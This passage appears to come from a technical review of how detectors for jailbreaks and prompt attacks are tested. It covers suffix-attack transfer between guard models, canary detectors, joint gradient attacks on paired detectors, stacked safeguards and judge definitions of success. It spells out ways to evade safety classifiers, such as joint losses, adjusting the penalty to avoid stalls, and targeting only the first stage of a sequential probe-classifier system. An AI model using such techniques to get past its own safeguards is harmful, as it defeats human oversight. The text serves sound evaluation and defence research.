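In another test, Leong took ten prompts with successful suffixes and scored them with four versions of a larger DeBERTa detector, saved at different stages of training. Of the 40 resulting scores, 14 were below 0.5, which looks like a transfer rate of 35%. But in 12 of those 14 cases, the detector had scored the prompt below 0.5 before the attack. Excluding those 12 leaves 28 cases in which the detector had caught the original prompt, and the suffix evaded it in 2, or 7%.

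Because of the same mistake, an earlier version of the paper claimed that a confident detector resists transfer. When the detector had rated the plain prompt at least 99% likely to be unsafe, 1 of 23 scores ended below 0.5, compared with 13 of 17 when it had been less confident. Leong has since withdrawn the claim, because in 12 of those 17 cases the detector had already missed the plain prompt. Among the prompts it had flagged, the comparison is 1 of 23 against 1 of 5, which is too little data to support a conclusion.

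Here, leaving out the starting scores made transfer look five times as common as it was. In the test on Llama Guard 3, the same omission could make transfer look rarer, because a prompt that it already scored as safe can't change from unsafe to safe. In a smaller set of 22 prompts that had fooled the DeBERTa detector, Llama Guard 3 gave 4 a score below 0.5. If 10 of the 50 prompts in the main test had started below 0.5, the result would be 0 of 40 with an upper bound of 8.8%, which is only slightly weaker.

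A transfer test also requires an attack that succeeded on the source model. Leong tried the reverse direction by optimising ten suffixes on Llama Guard 3 and testing them on two large commercial models, whose scores hardly changed. But Llama Guard 3 had already scored all ten prompts as safe without the suffixes, with an average of 0.057, so there was no detection to evade. Leong therefore doesn't treat this as a test of whether successful attacks on Llama Guard 3 transfer.

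#### Whether the suffixes made prompts look more dangerous

Leong makes the stronger claim that the suffixes made Llama Guard 3 rate the 22 prompts as more dangerous instead of safer. Their average score was 0.78, compared with 0.05 for a reference set, but the reference prompts were harmless, while the 22 were harmful requests with suffixes attached. A competent detector would give the harmful requests much higher scores even if the suffixes had no effect, so the comparison doesn't show that the suffixes raised the scores. In the test of 50 suffixes, some scores fell.

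Prompts with suffixes should be compared with the same requests without them. Leong did this with 20 large commercial models, which rated the risk of each prompt from 0 to 1. The 49 requests gave 980 pairs of scores, with an average difference close to zero, so the suffixes generally didn't make the prompts look more dangerous or safer on these models.

Some pairs were exceptions to the average. In 59 of the 980 pairs (6%), adding the suffix lowered the score from at least 0.5 to below 0.5, and most of these drops were large. One prompt had such a drop on 8 of the 20 models. Some of the 980 pairs started below 0.5, so the rate among those originally scored as unsafe must be somewhat higher than 6%. Transfer from the DeBERTa detector was therefore uncommon, but an attacker with many prompts could look for the ones that transfer.

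#### The tokeniser explanation

Leong suggests that these suffixes may fail to transfer because the detectors use different tokenisers. A sequence of 20 DeBERTa tokens becomes about 35 Llama Guard 3 tokens. Replacing one DeBERTa token can shift the boundaries of the Llama Guard tokens that follow, so a change that helps the attack on one detector may have an unrelated effect on the other.

Leong presents this as an untested hypothesis. The figure of 35 comes from 100 random token sequences, not from the attack suffixes. Tokenisers may not be the main cause, because some suffixes transferred between Llama 3.2 and Qwen, which have different vocabularies. Attacks on images also often transfer poorly between detectors, even though pixels need no text tokeniser. A proper test would compare pairs of detectors that share a tokeniser with pairs that don't, while keeping their size and training data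 as similar as possible.

### Borrowed attacks compared with direct ones

A tester who finds that attacks transfer poorly to a detector still needs to know how it does against an attack made for it before judging whether it is strong. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* reports both kinds of result for Llama Guard 2. The transferred attacks were made against detectors based on two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained either on Jigsaw, a set of comments written by people, or on ToxiGen. The attack replaced words in each text until the small detector mislabelled it. The table shows how often the altered text also changed Llama Guard 2's verdict from right to wrong.

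| Source detector and data | All texts | Toxic texts only |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 3.1% | 26.3% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 1.8% | 18.9% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 14.6% | 42.2% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 8.3% | 30.8% |

The direct attack on Llama Guard 2 succeeded on 80.45% of ToxiGen texts, which the paper contrasts with "near-zero" transfer. Transfer was near zero only in the Jigsaw results for all texts. Llama Guard 2 isn't designed to flag ordinary rudeness, and it labelled only about 6.5% of the toxic Jigsaw comments correctly, so the attack had very few correct labels to change. The transfer rates for toxic Jigsaw texts are higher than 6.5%, so they presumably count only the toxic texts that Llama Guard 2 had labelled correctly.

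On ToxiGen, the transferred attacks changed the verdict on 31–42% of toxic texts. This figure matters most for evasion because an attacker wants toxic text to pass and has little use for getting harmless text flagged. The lower figures in the first column combine toxic and harmless texts.

The direct attack is hard to compare with these results, for three reasons.

The attacks may have produced different kinds of input. The borrowed attacks changed embeddings and then replaced them with real tokens, so the result was text. The direct attack also changed embeddings, but the paper doesn't describe converting them back into tokens. Some of the gap may therefore exist because an attack on embeddings has more freedom than one that must produce text.

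The two success rates also measure different things. Llama Guard 2 classified 69.2% of ToxiGen texts correctly without an attack, so an attack could change at most 69.2% of its verdicts from right to wrong. The reported 80.45% must therefore include texts it had already mislabelled. If its accuracy was the same on the 2,000 texts in the direct attack, it classified about 1,384 of them correctly before the attack. At least 993 of the 1,609 reported successes must then have been changes from right to wrong, which is 72% of the 1,384. By the same measure, the borrowed ToxiGen attacks had success rates of about 21% and 12%.

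Finally, the direct result combines toxic and harmless texts and gives no separate figure for toxic ones. The best available comparison is therefore 12–21% for borrowed attacks against at least 72% for the direct one. This gap is still large, but smaller than the one between near zero and 80%, and it is unknown how much of it would remain if both attacks had to produce text.

Some of the transferred attacks that appear to succeed may not be evasion. The texts made to fool the BERT detector changed 14.6% of Llama Guard 2's ToxiGen verdicts from right to wrong, but its accuracy fell by only 7.9 percentage points, from 68.5% to 60.6%, so about 6.7% of verdicts must have changed from wrong to right. Rewording a text seems to change Llama Guard 2's verdict fairly often in both directions.

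*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it uses the same attack and measure of success throughout. It tests four guard models that read an image and a text together. The attack makes small changes to a harmless image so that the guard model flags it as unsafe. The altered images succeeded 75.6–85.9% of the time on the guard model they were made for, and 0.7–3.7% of the time on the other three. All four were easy to fool when attacked directly, but a tester who used only images made for a different guard model would have rated each at least 96% robust.

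The attack causes false alarms, so these figures don't measure recall. Attacks that help harmful images pass might transfer differently. Shi and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the different image encoders in the four models, so changes tuned to one encoder have little effect on another.

### Jailbreaks that never had to fool a detector

In target-to-detector transfer, the detection rate can still be too high even when every jailbreak in the test works on the target model. Ordinary GCG ignores the detector, so any effect on the detector's score is incidental and may help the attacker, hurt the attacker or make no difference.

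In tests by Zhang and colleagues on Llama 2, aiming the attacks at the four detectors lowered their detection rates and changed their ranking. HiddenDetect had the highest detection rate on ordinary GCG attacks and HSF the lowest, but when the attacks were aimed at the detectors, HSF caught the most and HiddenDetect almost none. Someone choosing among the four by their results on ordinary attacks would have rejected HSF, even though its detection rate fell the least under direct attack.

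### Choosing the source models

When testers can't attack a detector directly, for example because its owner keeps the weights private and limits the number of queries, they have to rely on transfer. The result then depends heavily on the source models they choose. The most detailed evidence comes from images. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors to tell manipulated pictures of faces from real ones, combining six network designs (backbones) with two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data.

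For each detector, they altered 2,000 manipulated images so that the detector would accept them as real, then tested the images on the other 59. They used a version of AutoAttack and a second attack, CW-EOT, which looks for changes that still work when the image is slightly rotated, moved, resized or blurred with noise. They counted success only on images that the tested detector had labelled correctly before the attack, which avoids the baseline problem in Leong's test.

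| How the attacker chose sources | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| The tested detector itself | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| One other detector, on average | 7.2% | 19.5% |
| Best of all other detectors for each image | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| Best of the dissimilar detectors for each image | 29.7% | 62.6% |

A "dissimilar" source here had a different backbone from the tested detector and was not trained on that detector's full set of manipulated images. With both attacks combined, the best dissimilar source succeeded on 64.5% of images.

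A tester with one randomly chosen source would usually have concluded that these detectors were fairly robust to transfer. Using many sources would have led to the opposite conclusion, provided the tester counted an image as a success if any source produced a version that got through. Averaging over the sources doesn't help, because the average includes all the poor matches.

Much of the increase probably comes from the number of tries. If each of 59 sources had an independent 7.2% chance of success on every image, at least one would succeed on about 99% of images, more than the 91.9% that Mamede and colleagues observed. The best-source figures are upper limits for an attacker who gets no feedback, since that attacker wouldn't know which version of an image to send. An attacker who can submit many versions and see which ones pass could approach those figures. A report should therefore state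 how many sources the tester used and how many tries the attacker would need.

The study also measured which similarities between the source and the tested detector were associated with better transfer. The table shows how many percentage points each similarity added to the success rate, with the other measured properties held constant.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
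| Same kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same broad family of network | 3.7 | 7.1 |

AutoAttack transferred best from source models that shared the target's backbone, while for CW-EOT, sharing the target's pretraining or training data mattered more than sharing its backbone. A tester who varies only the architecture of the source models could therefore miss the best ones.

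These results may not carry over in detail to text, where an attack has to swap whole tokens. Mamede and colleagues also trained each kind of detector only once, so they couldn't measure how much transfer varies between training runs. But the broad lesson should hold for text too, since a low success rate from one source may only mean the source was a poor match.

#### When the source is a near copy

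Good transfer can also make a detector look weaker than it is. If a tester develops attacks on a second detector, trained from the same public model and on the same data as the one under test, the attack is close to white-box. Presenting the result as what an outsider could do with no knowledge of the detector understates its protection against such outsiders.

In the deepfake study, AutoAttack's best-source success rate fell from 91.9% to 29.7% when Mamede and colleagues removed the sources that resembled the tested detector. CW-EOT's fell less, from 90.0% to 62.6%, so this resemblance matters more for some attacks than for others. Removing sources also left fewer to try, which would have lowered both rates somewhat anyway.

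The evidence that near copies help against text detectors is weaker. In Leong's test, the four versions of the larger DeBERTa detector came from a single training run, but transfer succeeded in only 2 of the 28 eligible cases. Another classifier with the same architecture and fine-tuning data as the small DeBERTa detector disagreed sharply with it on 46 of the 49 prompts that the small detector scored as safe after the attack. These samples are small, and stronger or longer searches might produce suffixes that transfer better, but the results suggest that a similar design doesn't guarantee transfer when the attack has to use tokens.

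A near copy of the detector is a fair source for transfer attacks if attackers could build one themselves. Many detectors are public models with some further training, and an attacker who guesses which public model was used can start from the same one. If the developer also trained the detector on public data, the attacker can build a close copy, and a test that excludes such copies would overstate the detector's robustness. If the starting model and the data are both private, results from dissimilar sources are more relevant. Testers can report results from near copies and dissimilar sources separately, so that readers can use the ones that match the attackers they are worried about.

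## Whether a second detector helps

Leong's suffixes fooled one detector and usually failed on others, which suggests running two detectors as a simple defence. The system can block a prompt if either detector flags it, or raise an alarm when the two scores differ a lot. A second detector used for such an alarm is called a canary.

The argument for a second detector starts from arithmetic. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. In general, if they miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the attacks, the share that both miss is

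*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With ρ = 0.5, two detectors that each miss 10% both miss 5.5%.

The formula is exact for the prompts that the tester measured. But if the attacker made those prompts to fool only one detector, the result doesn't apply to prompts made to fool both. Suppose GCG finds 100 suffixes that fool detector A, and 95 of them have no effect on detector B, the canary. If B would flag all the requests without suffixes, it will flag at least those 95 prompts. The tester would then report that the canary caught at least 95% of successful attacks, even though the attacker never tried to fool it.

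### Low transfer and joint attacks

Research on images shows that a combination of detectors can be vulnerable even when attacks on one detector rarely fool the others. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three published detectors of altered images and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. One of the detectors measures how unusual a classifier's activations are. Images made to fool it fooled the other two only 18% and 21% of the time. A tester who had attacked only that detector might have expected each of the others to catch about 80% of attacks.

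The researchers then attacked all three at once, using the highest of the three scores as the evasion term. The average change to an image was 0.11 with no detector and 0.18 with all three, which was still too small to see. He and colleagues suggest that combining the detectors added little because attacks transfer between them. Some attacks did transfer well. Images made to fool either of the other two detectors also fooled the detector of unusual activations, 92% of the time for one and 96% for the other. But a joint attack doesn't need transfer, because it uses the gradients of every detector.

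The same researchers also beat feature squeezing, an early detector based on disagreement. It runs a classifier on an image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. A simplified version had been right 87.5% of the time on small colour photographs against attacks not designed to evade it. But the researchers found a successful attack for every photograph they tried. The attacked images looked less suspicious than the originals, with an average disagreement of 0.168 compared with 0.225.

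### What the attacker knows about the canary

Leong tested canaries for text detectors against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The table calls the detector under attack the main detector.

| What the attacker knows and does | Result |
|---|---|
| Ignores the canary | Llama Guard raised an alarm on 37 of 49 prompts, the best canary on 46 and the best pair on 48 |
| Knows a canary exists and hopes for transfer | 2 of 28 eligible scores fell below the canary's threshold |
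| Has both sets of weights and lowers both scores | Both detectors passed 11 of 20 prompts, including 6 of the 13 that both had first scored unsafe |
| Has both sets of weights and penalises disagreement | Both detectors passed 6 of 20 prompts |

The rows aren't all directly comparable. In the top row, the main detector is the small DeBERTa classifier. The other rows use versions of a larger DeBERTa model, because the joint attacks needed two detectors with the same architecture.

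For the top row, Leong ran GCG against the small classifier on 100 prompts, and 49 ended with a score below 0.5, including two that had started below 0.5. The canary raised an alarm if its score differed from the main detector's by more than a threshold. Leong set the threshold so that 5% of unattacked inputs would raise an alarm. Adding a third canary to the best pair caught no additional attacks.

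With random suffixes of the same length, Llama Guard raised an alarm on only 6 of the 49 prompts. Leong correctly concludes that the alarm responds to the attack and not to gibberish in general, but the control doesn't show that the canary can resist an attack. Leong had selected the 49 prompts because their GCG suffixes left the main detector's score below 0.5, so any other classifier that still recognised the harmful request would disagree with the main detector. A random suffix seldom lowers the main detector's score that far, so both detectors usually flag the request.

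Leong also used large commercial models as canaries, with a simpler rule. The alarm sounds if the canary scores a prompt at 0.5 or above and the main detector scores it below 0.5. GPT-4o mini caught 41 of the 49 prompts and gave false alarms on 7 of 1,000 harmless ones. If the system blocks a prompt whenever the main detector flags it or this alarm sounds, it blocks exactly the prompts that at least one of the two models flags, so checking for disagreement adds nothing beyond using the canary as an ordinary second detector.

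An alarm based on the size of the gap between the two scores can catch less than the canary alone. If a prompt scores 0.45 on the main detector and 0.6 on the canary, and the alarm requires a gap of 0.3, the prompt gets through, although the canary would have flagged it. The alarm also misses prompts that fool both detectors equally well.

### Optimising against both detectors

An attacker with the weights of both detectors can put both scores in the loss. Leong used

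*L* = 0.5*L*_A + 0.5*L*_B,

where *L*_A is the evasion loss for the main detector and *L*_B the one for the canary. The search ran for 50 steps on each of 20 prompts, and 11 prompts ended with both scores below 0.5. But 5 of those 11 had started with the main detector already scoring them as safe. Among the 13 prompts that both detectors had first scored as unsafe, the attack succeeded on 6, or 46%. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 71%.

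A flaw in how the attack used gradients may also have weakened it. GCG estimates the effect of a new token by combining the gradient with that token's embedding. Each detector has its own embeddings, so the program should calculate the estimate separately for each detector and add the results. Leong's program used the main detector's embeddings for both gradients. If the canary's embeddings differ, its estimates are wrong, and good swaps may not reach the shortlist. The two detectors were versions of one model, so their embeddings may have been similar and the error small, but Leong didn't measure it. The successes are genuine because the program used both detectors' real scores to choose among the shortlisted swaps.

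As in Leong's other tests, the attacks didn't also have to get a harmful answer from a target model. Leong also didn't try a joint attack on DeBERTa and Llama Guard, whose different tokenisers would complicate the shortlist. The tests therefore don't show how Llama Guard's 37 of 49 would change if the attacker knew about it.

### Why some attacks stopped at 0.75

Another attacker in Leong's tests tried to fool the main detector while keeping the two scores close together. The loss was

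*L* = *f*_A + λ(*f*_B − *f*_A)²,

where *f*_A is the main detector's score, *f*_B is the canary's, and λ sets the penalty for disagreement. With λ = 2, the main detector still flagged 14 of the 20 prompts at the end of the search. Nine of those 14 had *f*_A between 0.745 and 0.758 and *f*_B close to 1.

The loss function explains this number. If the canary's score stays at 1, the loss depends only on *f*_A:

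*L* = *f*_A + 2(1 − *f*_A)².

Its derivative is 1 − 4(1 − *f*_A), which is zero at *f*_A = 0.75. For any λ and fixed *f*_B, the derivative is 1 − 2λ(*f*_B − *f*_A), so the loss is lowest where *f*_B exceeds *f*_A by 1/(2λ), if that point is within the range of possible scores. The table gives the loss for several pairs of scores at λ = 2.

| Main detector, *f*_A | Canary, *f*_B | Loss |
|---|---|---|
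| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 1.055 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the search has reached scores of 0.75 and 1. A swap that lowers *f*_A to 0.45 would get the prompt past the main detector, but it would raise the loss from 0.875 to 1.055. In two cases, the main detector had narrowly passed the original prompts, with scores of 0.476 and 0.498, but the attacker's loss led the search to raise both scores to about 0.75, so the detector flagged both prompts.

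The lowest possible loss is 0, when both detectors are completely fooled. To get from the stall to 0, the search needs swaps that also lower the canary's score. Leong's program chose its shortlist using the main detector's gradient alone and used the canary only to rank the results, so the shortlist wasn't chosen to include such swaps.

The stall therefore comes from this loss and this search. A loss of *f*_A + *f*_B has no minimum at 0.75, because lowering either score while the other stays the same lowers the loss. Once both scores are near zero, they agree, so no alarm sounds. The attacker could also start with λ = 0 and raise it gradually, which Leong didn't test. Neither change guarantees success. If no available swap lowers the canary's score, the attacker can't fool the main detector while keeping the gap below 0.5, whatever the loss. In that case the canary's resistance stops the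 attack, but a stall at 0.75 isn't evidence of that resistance.

Leong repeated the test with five values of λ on 20 new prompts. The share of prompts that the main detector still flagged rose from 25% at λ = 0.5 to 60% at λ = 8. At λ = 8, the median gap among the blocked prompts was 0.0625, exactly the predicted 1/16. The attacker chooses λ, so a defender can't count on the stall.

The share of attacks blocked also failed to replicate. It was 70% (14 of 20) for the original pair of detectors and 30% (3 of 10) for another pair from the same training run. On the fresh prompts, the original pair blocked 50% at the same λ. With samples this small, chance could explain much of the variation. The position of the stall did replicate, as expected from the algebra: the three blocked attacks on the other pair stopped at gaps of 0.250, 0.250 and 0.242. The algebra doesn't determine how often attacks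 get stuck there.

### How much layered safeguards overlap

Companies often stack several safeguards in the hope that each will catch what the others miss. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether this happens, and Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, call theirs the first systematic study of combined defences that they know of. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that "diversity" can mean three different things:

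- Whether the same harmful requests succeed when the attacker makes a new prompt for each safeguard.
- Whether the safeguards miss the same prompts when they all receive identical ones.
- How often an attacker succeeds against the whole stack, compared with what the separate results would predict.

The study put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B: a filter for unlikely text, a check for odd tokens, a guard model, two activation probes, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and a method that takes a majority vote over randomly altered copies of the prompt. It used 100 harmful requests and repeated the main experiments three times.

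The study describes two optimising attacks. One is a genetic search that recombines fluent sentences placed before the request. The other is a gradient search, similar to GCG, that takes up to 150 steps to find a 20-token suffix. The main results come from the genetic search. The tables also include a fixed suffix and the plain requests, but they have no separate row for the gradient search, so the study offers little evidence about gradient attacks on a stack.

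When the genetic search attacked each safeguard separately, it tended to succeed on the same requests. The correlation between two safeguards' failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for pairs that didn't include the guard model. Much of this correlation reflects how easy some requests are to get answered even without a safeguard, rather than a shared weakness. Two runs of the attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. When Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for how often each request succeeded on the undefended model, 71% of the correlation between safeguards disappeared.

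In the test with identical prompts, several safeguards blocked almost nothing. Of 800 attack prompts, the text filter and one probe blocked none, the token check blocked 7, the other probe blocked 30, and the guard model blocked 786. The text filter and the first probe missed exactly the same prompts, despite their different designs, because each missed all of them.

The table shows the results of attacking whole stacks with the genetic search. The prediction counts the requests that succeeded against every member separately. With no safeguard, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests.

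| Stack | Attack success | Predicted | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Text filter and token check | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Two probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Probe and system prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token check and majority vote | 66% | 59% | 65% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The stack of six lowered attack success by about 7 percentage points compared with its best member. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that testing safeguards separately leads to overly optimistic predictions of how well they work together, and attribute the gap between predicted and actual results to interactions between the safeguards.

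Luck in the search could also explain much of the gap for the pairs. A request counts towards the prediction only if every separate search succeeds, so one unlucky search excludes it. If two runs on the undefended model each succeeded on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62 between their outcomes, both would succeed on about 67%. That is close to the predictions for three of the four pairs, even though the calculation includes no safeguards.

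The full stack did well because of the guard model, which did well against only one kind of attack. The genetic search got past it on 3% of requests. An attack in which a language model rewrote its own prompts got past it on 19%, with about a thirtieth as many attempts. That attack succeeded on 22% of requests with no safeguard, so the guard model lowered its success rate by only about 3 percentage points.

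### False positives of the whole system

A second detector usually adds false alarms as well as detections. If the system blocks whatever either detector flags, and their false positive rates are φ₁ and φ₂, the combined rate is at least the larger of the two and at most φ₁ + φ₂. If the false alarms are independent, it is

1 − (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂).

Leong set each canary to have a false alarm rate of about 5%, so the best pair had a rate of between 5% and 10%. That pair caught 48 of the 49 prompts, while the best single canary caught 46. Leong didn't adjust the thresholds for the pair. If the best single canary had been allowed as many false alarms as the pair, it might also have caught 48.

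For a fair comparison, the tester fixes the false positive rate of the complete system and sets the thresholds to match. With two detectors whose false alarms are independent, a total of 1% allows each about 0.5%, so each needs a higher threshold and catches fewer attacks than it would alone. Suppose detector A catches 80% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, and adding detector B raises these figures to 86% and 2%. If A alone would catch 88% at 2%, lowering A's threshold would work better than adding B.

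The tester also has to measure the false positive rate on the assembled system. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each safeguard with an adjustable threshold to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. They then tried 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. Without safeguards, Vicuna refused 8 of these. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the prompts were refused at least once, but the assembled stack refused 83. Some safeguards change the prompt or the instructions the model receives, so together they caused refusals none of them had caused alone. On Llama 2, the full stack stopped all 300 attacks but also refused all 100 harmless prompts, the same result as refusing every prompt.

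The best evidence for a second detector comes from a test that did control false positives. Cunningham and colleagues combined an activation probe with a classifier by taking a weighted average of their raw scores. They set every system, single or combined, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the combination let through fewer attacks than either detector alone, and fewer than two separate classifiers combined. The probe's scores also correlated less with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other, which suggests that the probe picked up different signs of harm.

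This was still a static test. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used to report the results, although equal weights did nearly as well. They later had people attack a deployed version directly, and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. An earlier system with two separate classifiers had five in 569,000. At that rate one would expect 1.7 in 198,000, so the difference could easily be chance. The result shows that the combined system is hard for people to beat, and the system refused only 0.05% of real traffic. But the attackers had no access to the model weights, so the result doesn't show how the system would do against a joint gradient attack.

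The deployed system also runs its detectors in sequence, rather than blocking whatever either one flags. The probe checks every exchange, and the classifier checks only the roughly 5.5% whose probe score passes a low threshold. This saves a lot of computation, but an attacker who keeps the probe's score below that threshold never has to evade the classifier. A gradient attack on this system could therefore start with the probe alone, and a tester who included both detectors in the loss from the beginning might make the attack harder than it needs to be.

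## Deciding which attacks succeeded

In most tests, a program called a judge classifies the target model's reply as harmful or not, and the judge's mistakes distort the attack success rate. They can also distort a detector's recall, because the judge's labels determine which attacks count as successful.

### Three denominators

Suppose a tester makes *n* attempts and the detector flags *F* of them. With the detector off, *W* of the *n* attempts draw a harmful reply. The detector lets *P* of those *W* through, and a later check catches *C* of those *P*. The table shows three rates the tester could report, with an invented example where *n* = 200, *F* = 110, *W* = 120, *P* = 70 and *C* = 21.

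| Denominator | Formula | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | *F*/*n* | What share of attempts does the detector flag? | 55% |
| Attempts that work without the detector | (*W* − *P*)/*W* | What share of working attacks does the detector stop? | 42% |
| Attempts that work and pass the detector | *C*/*P* | What share of the remaining attacks does a later check stop? | 30% |

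Dividing *P* by *n* gives the attack success rate against the system with its detector, which is 35% here before the later check.

The detection rate over all attempts is useful to a company looking for suspicious accounts, since even a failed attack is evidence about the person who sent it. The rate over successful attempts measures how much harm the detector prevents. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports the second rate for a monitor that adds up signs of harmful intent over a conversation. The monitor flagged only 12.1% of the jailbreaks that worked.

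*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that checks prompts and then replies. To evaluate the reply check, the paper counts only the confirmed jailbreaks that the prompt check missed and reports the share that the reply check caught. With ChatGLM3-6B as the target model, the prompt check had a detection rate of 93.1% and the whole system had 93.9%. If both figures cover the same prompts, the reply check caught only about 12% of what the prompt check missed.

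*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tests safeguards for AI agents that act in a physical setting, and it reports evasion and success separately. Its bypass rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which the safeguard never intervenes. Its hazard success rate is typically lower, because the agent may fail to carry out an instruction that got past the safeguard.

### Working attacks and failed ones

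*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow et al., 2025) reports detection rates with and without the failed attempts. Piet, Chow and colleagues made 32 general-purpose suffixes with AutoDAN, a genetic search, and 24 with GCG, then combined each with 50 harmful requests. Of the 1,600 AutoDAN prompts, 77% drew harmful replies, as did 74% of the 1,200 GCG prompts.

They tested two detectors on these prompts. One is a prompt classifier that retrains every week on its own labels. The other, which they call active monitoring, first checks whether the target model's reply looks harmful. If so, it separates the jailbreak from the request, replaces the request with ten other harmful ones, and flags the prompt if the new replies cover at least five kinds of harm.

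| Detector and attack | Flagged, all prompts | Flagged, prompts that drew harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Active monitoring, AutoDAN | 40% | 51% |
| Active monitoring, GCG | 59% | 79% |
| Prompt classifier, AutoDAN | 9% | 10% |
| Prompt classifier, GCG | 12% | 14% |

Including failed attempts lowered both detectors' apparent recall here, though it can inflate recall in other cases. Active monitoring flagged almost none of the failed prompts, because it flags a prompt only when the reply looks harmful. The prompt classifier's figures imply that it flagged about 6% of the failed prompts, also a lower rate than on the successful ones. On the main collection of human-written jailbreaks, active monitoring caught 81.5% of all attempts and 95.9% of those that drew harmful replies.

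A jailbreak that produces a harmless reply may still be effective. Piet and colleagues combined such jailbreaks with ten new harmful requests, and some of the jailbreaks worked well. The original request had probably been too mild to produce a harmful answer. To find out whether a jailbreak works, a tester therefore needs to try it with clearly harmful requests.

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found a case in which leaving out the failed attempts barely changed the picture. The study put 210 prompt injections into emails and tables, then gave these to two small Qwen2.5 models to summarise. The injections worked 41% of the time on the 7B model and 43% on the 3B model. For the two larger detectors, about 39–44% of the injections they missed worked, compared with 37–46% of those they caught. Recall was therefore similar with either denominator, as the published figures imply:

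| Detector | Recall, all injections | Recall, those that worked on the 7B model | Recall, those that worked on the 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 44% | 40% | 47% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 5% | 3% | 2% |

One reason may be that these detectors were responding to something other than the attack. ProtectAI's detector flagged 40% of the harmless documents but only 32% of the injections. If a detector's verdict depends little on whether a document contains an attack, there is no reason to expect it to depend on whether the attack works.

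The result is also imprecise. With the 7B model, the 95% confidence intervals for ProtectAI's detector are 31–46% for missed injections and 34–58% for caught ones, so a sizeable difference is possible. Biswas pooled different kinds of injection, so differences within each kind could cancel out.

The choice of denominator mattered much more when Biswas attacked the detectors. A language model wrote four new versions of each of 91 injections as ordinary prose, and the attack kept the version that the detector scored lowest. The miss rate of Prompt Guard 2 86M rose from 59% to 99%, but only 15% of the rewritten injections both passed the detector and worked on the 3B model.

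Of the 210 original injections, 23% did both, so the rewriting may have left the attacker worse off. However, the two sets contain different mixes of injections, and their confidence intervals overlap. The search chose versions by the detector's score alone. A stronger search could look for versions that do both, so Biswas treats the 15% as a lower bound.

### How judges define success

Judges can disagree because they apply different definitions of success. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used set of harmful requests with its own classifier, counts code that clearly attempts the harmful task even if it contains errors. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures separately whether the model answers and whether the answer is correct. If *U*₀ is the original model's accuracy and *U*ⱼ its accuracy on the questions it answers after a jailbreak, the tax is

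(*U*₀ − *U*ⱼ)/*U*₀.

A jailbreak that gets an answer every time but halves the model's accuracy has a success rate of 100% and a jailbreak tax of 50%. The right definition of success depends on the threat. Wrong instructions for making a weapon may be useless, but a threatening letter can do harm even if it is full of factual errors.

In October 2026, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed how much the choice of judge can matter. They ran eight attacks on 50 harmful requests and used three judges:

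- Keyword matching counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
- A fine-tuned classifier gives each reply a risk score and counts scores above 0.5.
- The language model Qwen3-30B follows the published StrongREJECT instructions. A refusal scores 0, and any other reply scores (*s* + *c* − 2)/8, where *s* and *c* are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. Scores above 0.5 count as successes.

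The table shows some of the results for the target model Vicuna-7B.

| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 4% | 24% |
| GCG | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 4% | 64% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 92% | 18% | 100% |
| Translation into rarer languages | 100% | 80% | 6% |

GCG succeeded on 45 of the 50 requests by keyword matching and on 17 by Qwen3-30B's stricter standard. By that stricter standard, Vicuna had already answered 12 of the requests without a suffix, so the suffixes added only five successes. Translation scored highest by keyword matching because 31 of Vicuna's 50 replies only translated the request back into English, and so contained no refusal phrases.

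The choice of judge affects a detector's measured recall as well as an attack's success rate. Suppose a detector misses 10 of the 17 GCG prompts that succeeded under the stricter judge and flags all the others. Its recall is 41% under that judge, but 78% under keyword matching if the 45 successes found by keyword matching include all 17.

The gap doesn't prove that 34% is correct, because Nguyen and colleagues did not systematically check Qwen3-30B against human labels. The classifier's GCG rate is close to Qwen3-30B's, but their AutoDAN rates differ sharply, so the match on GCG may be a coincidence.

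### How often judges are wrong

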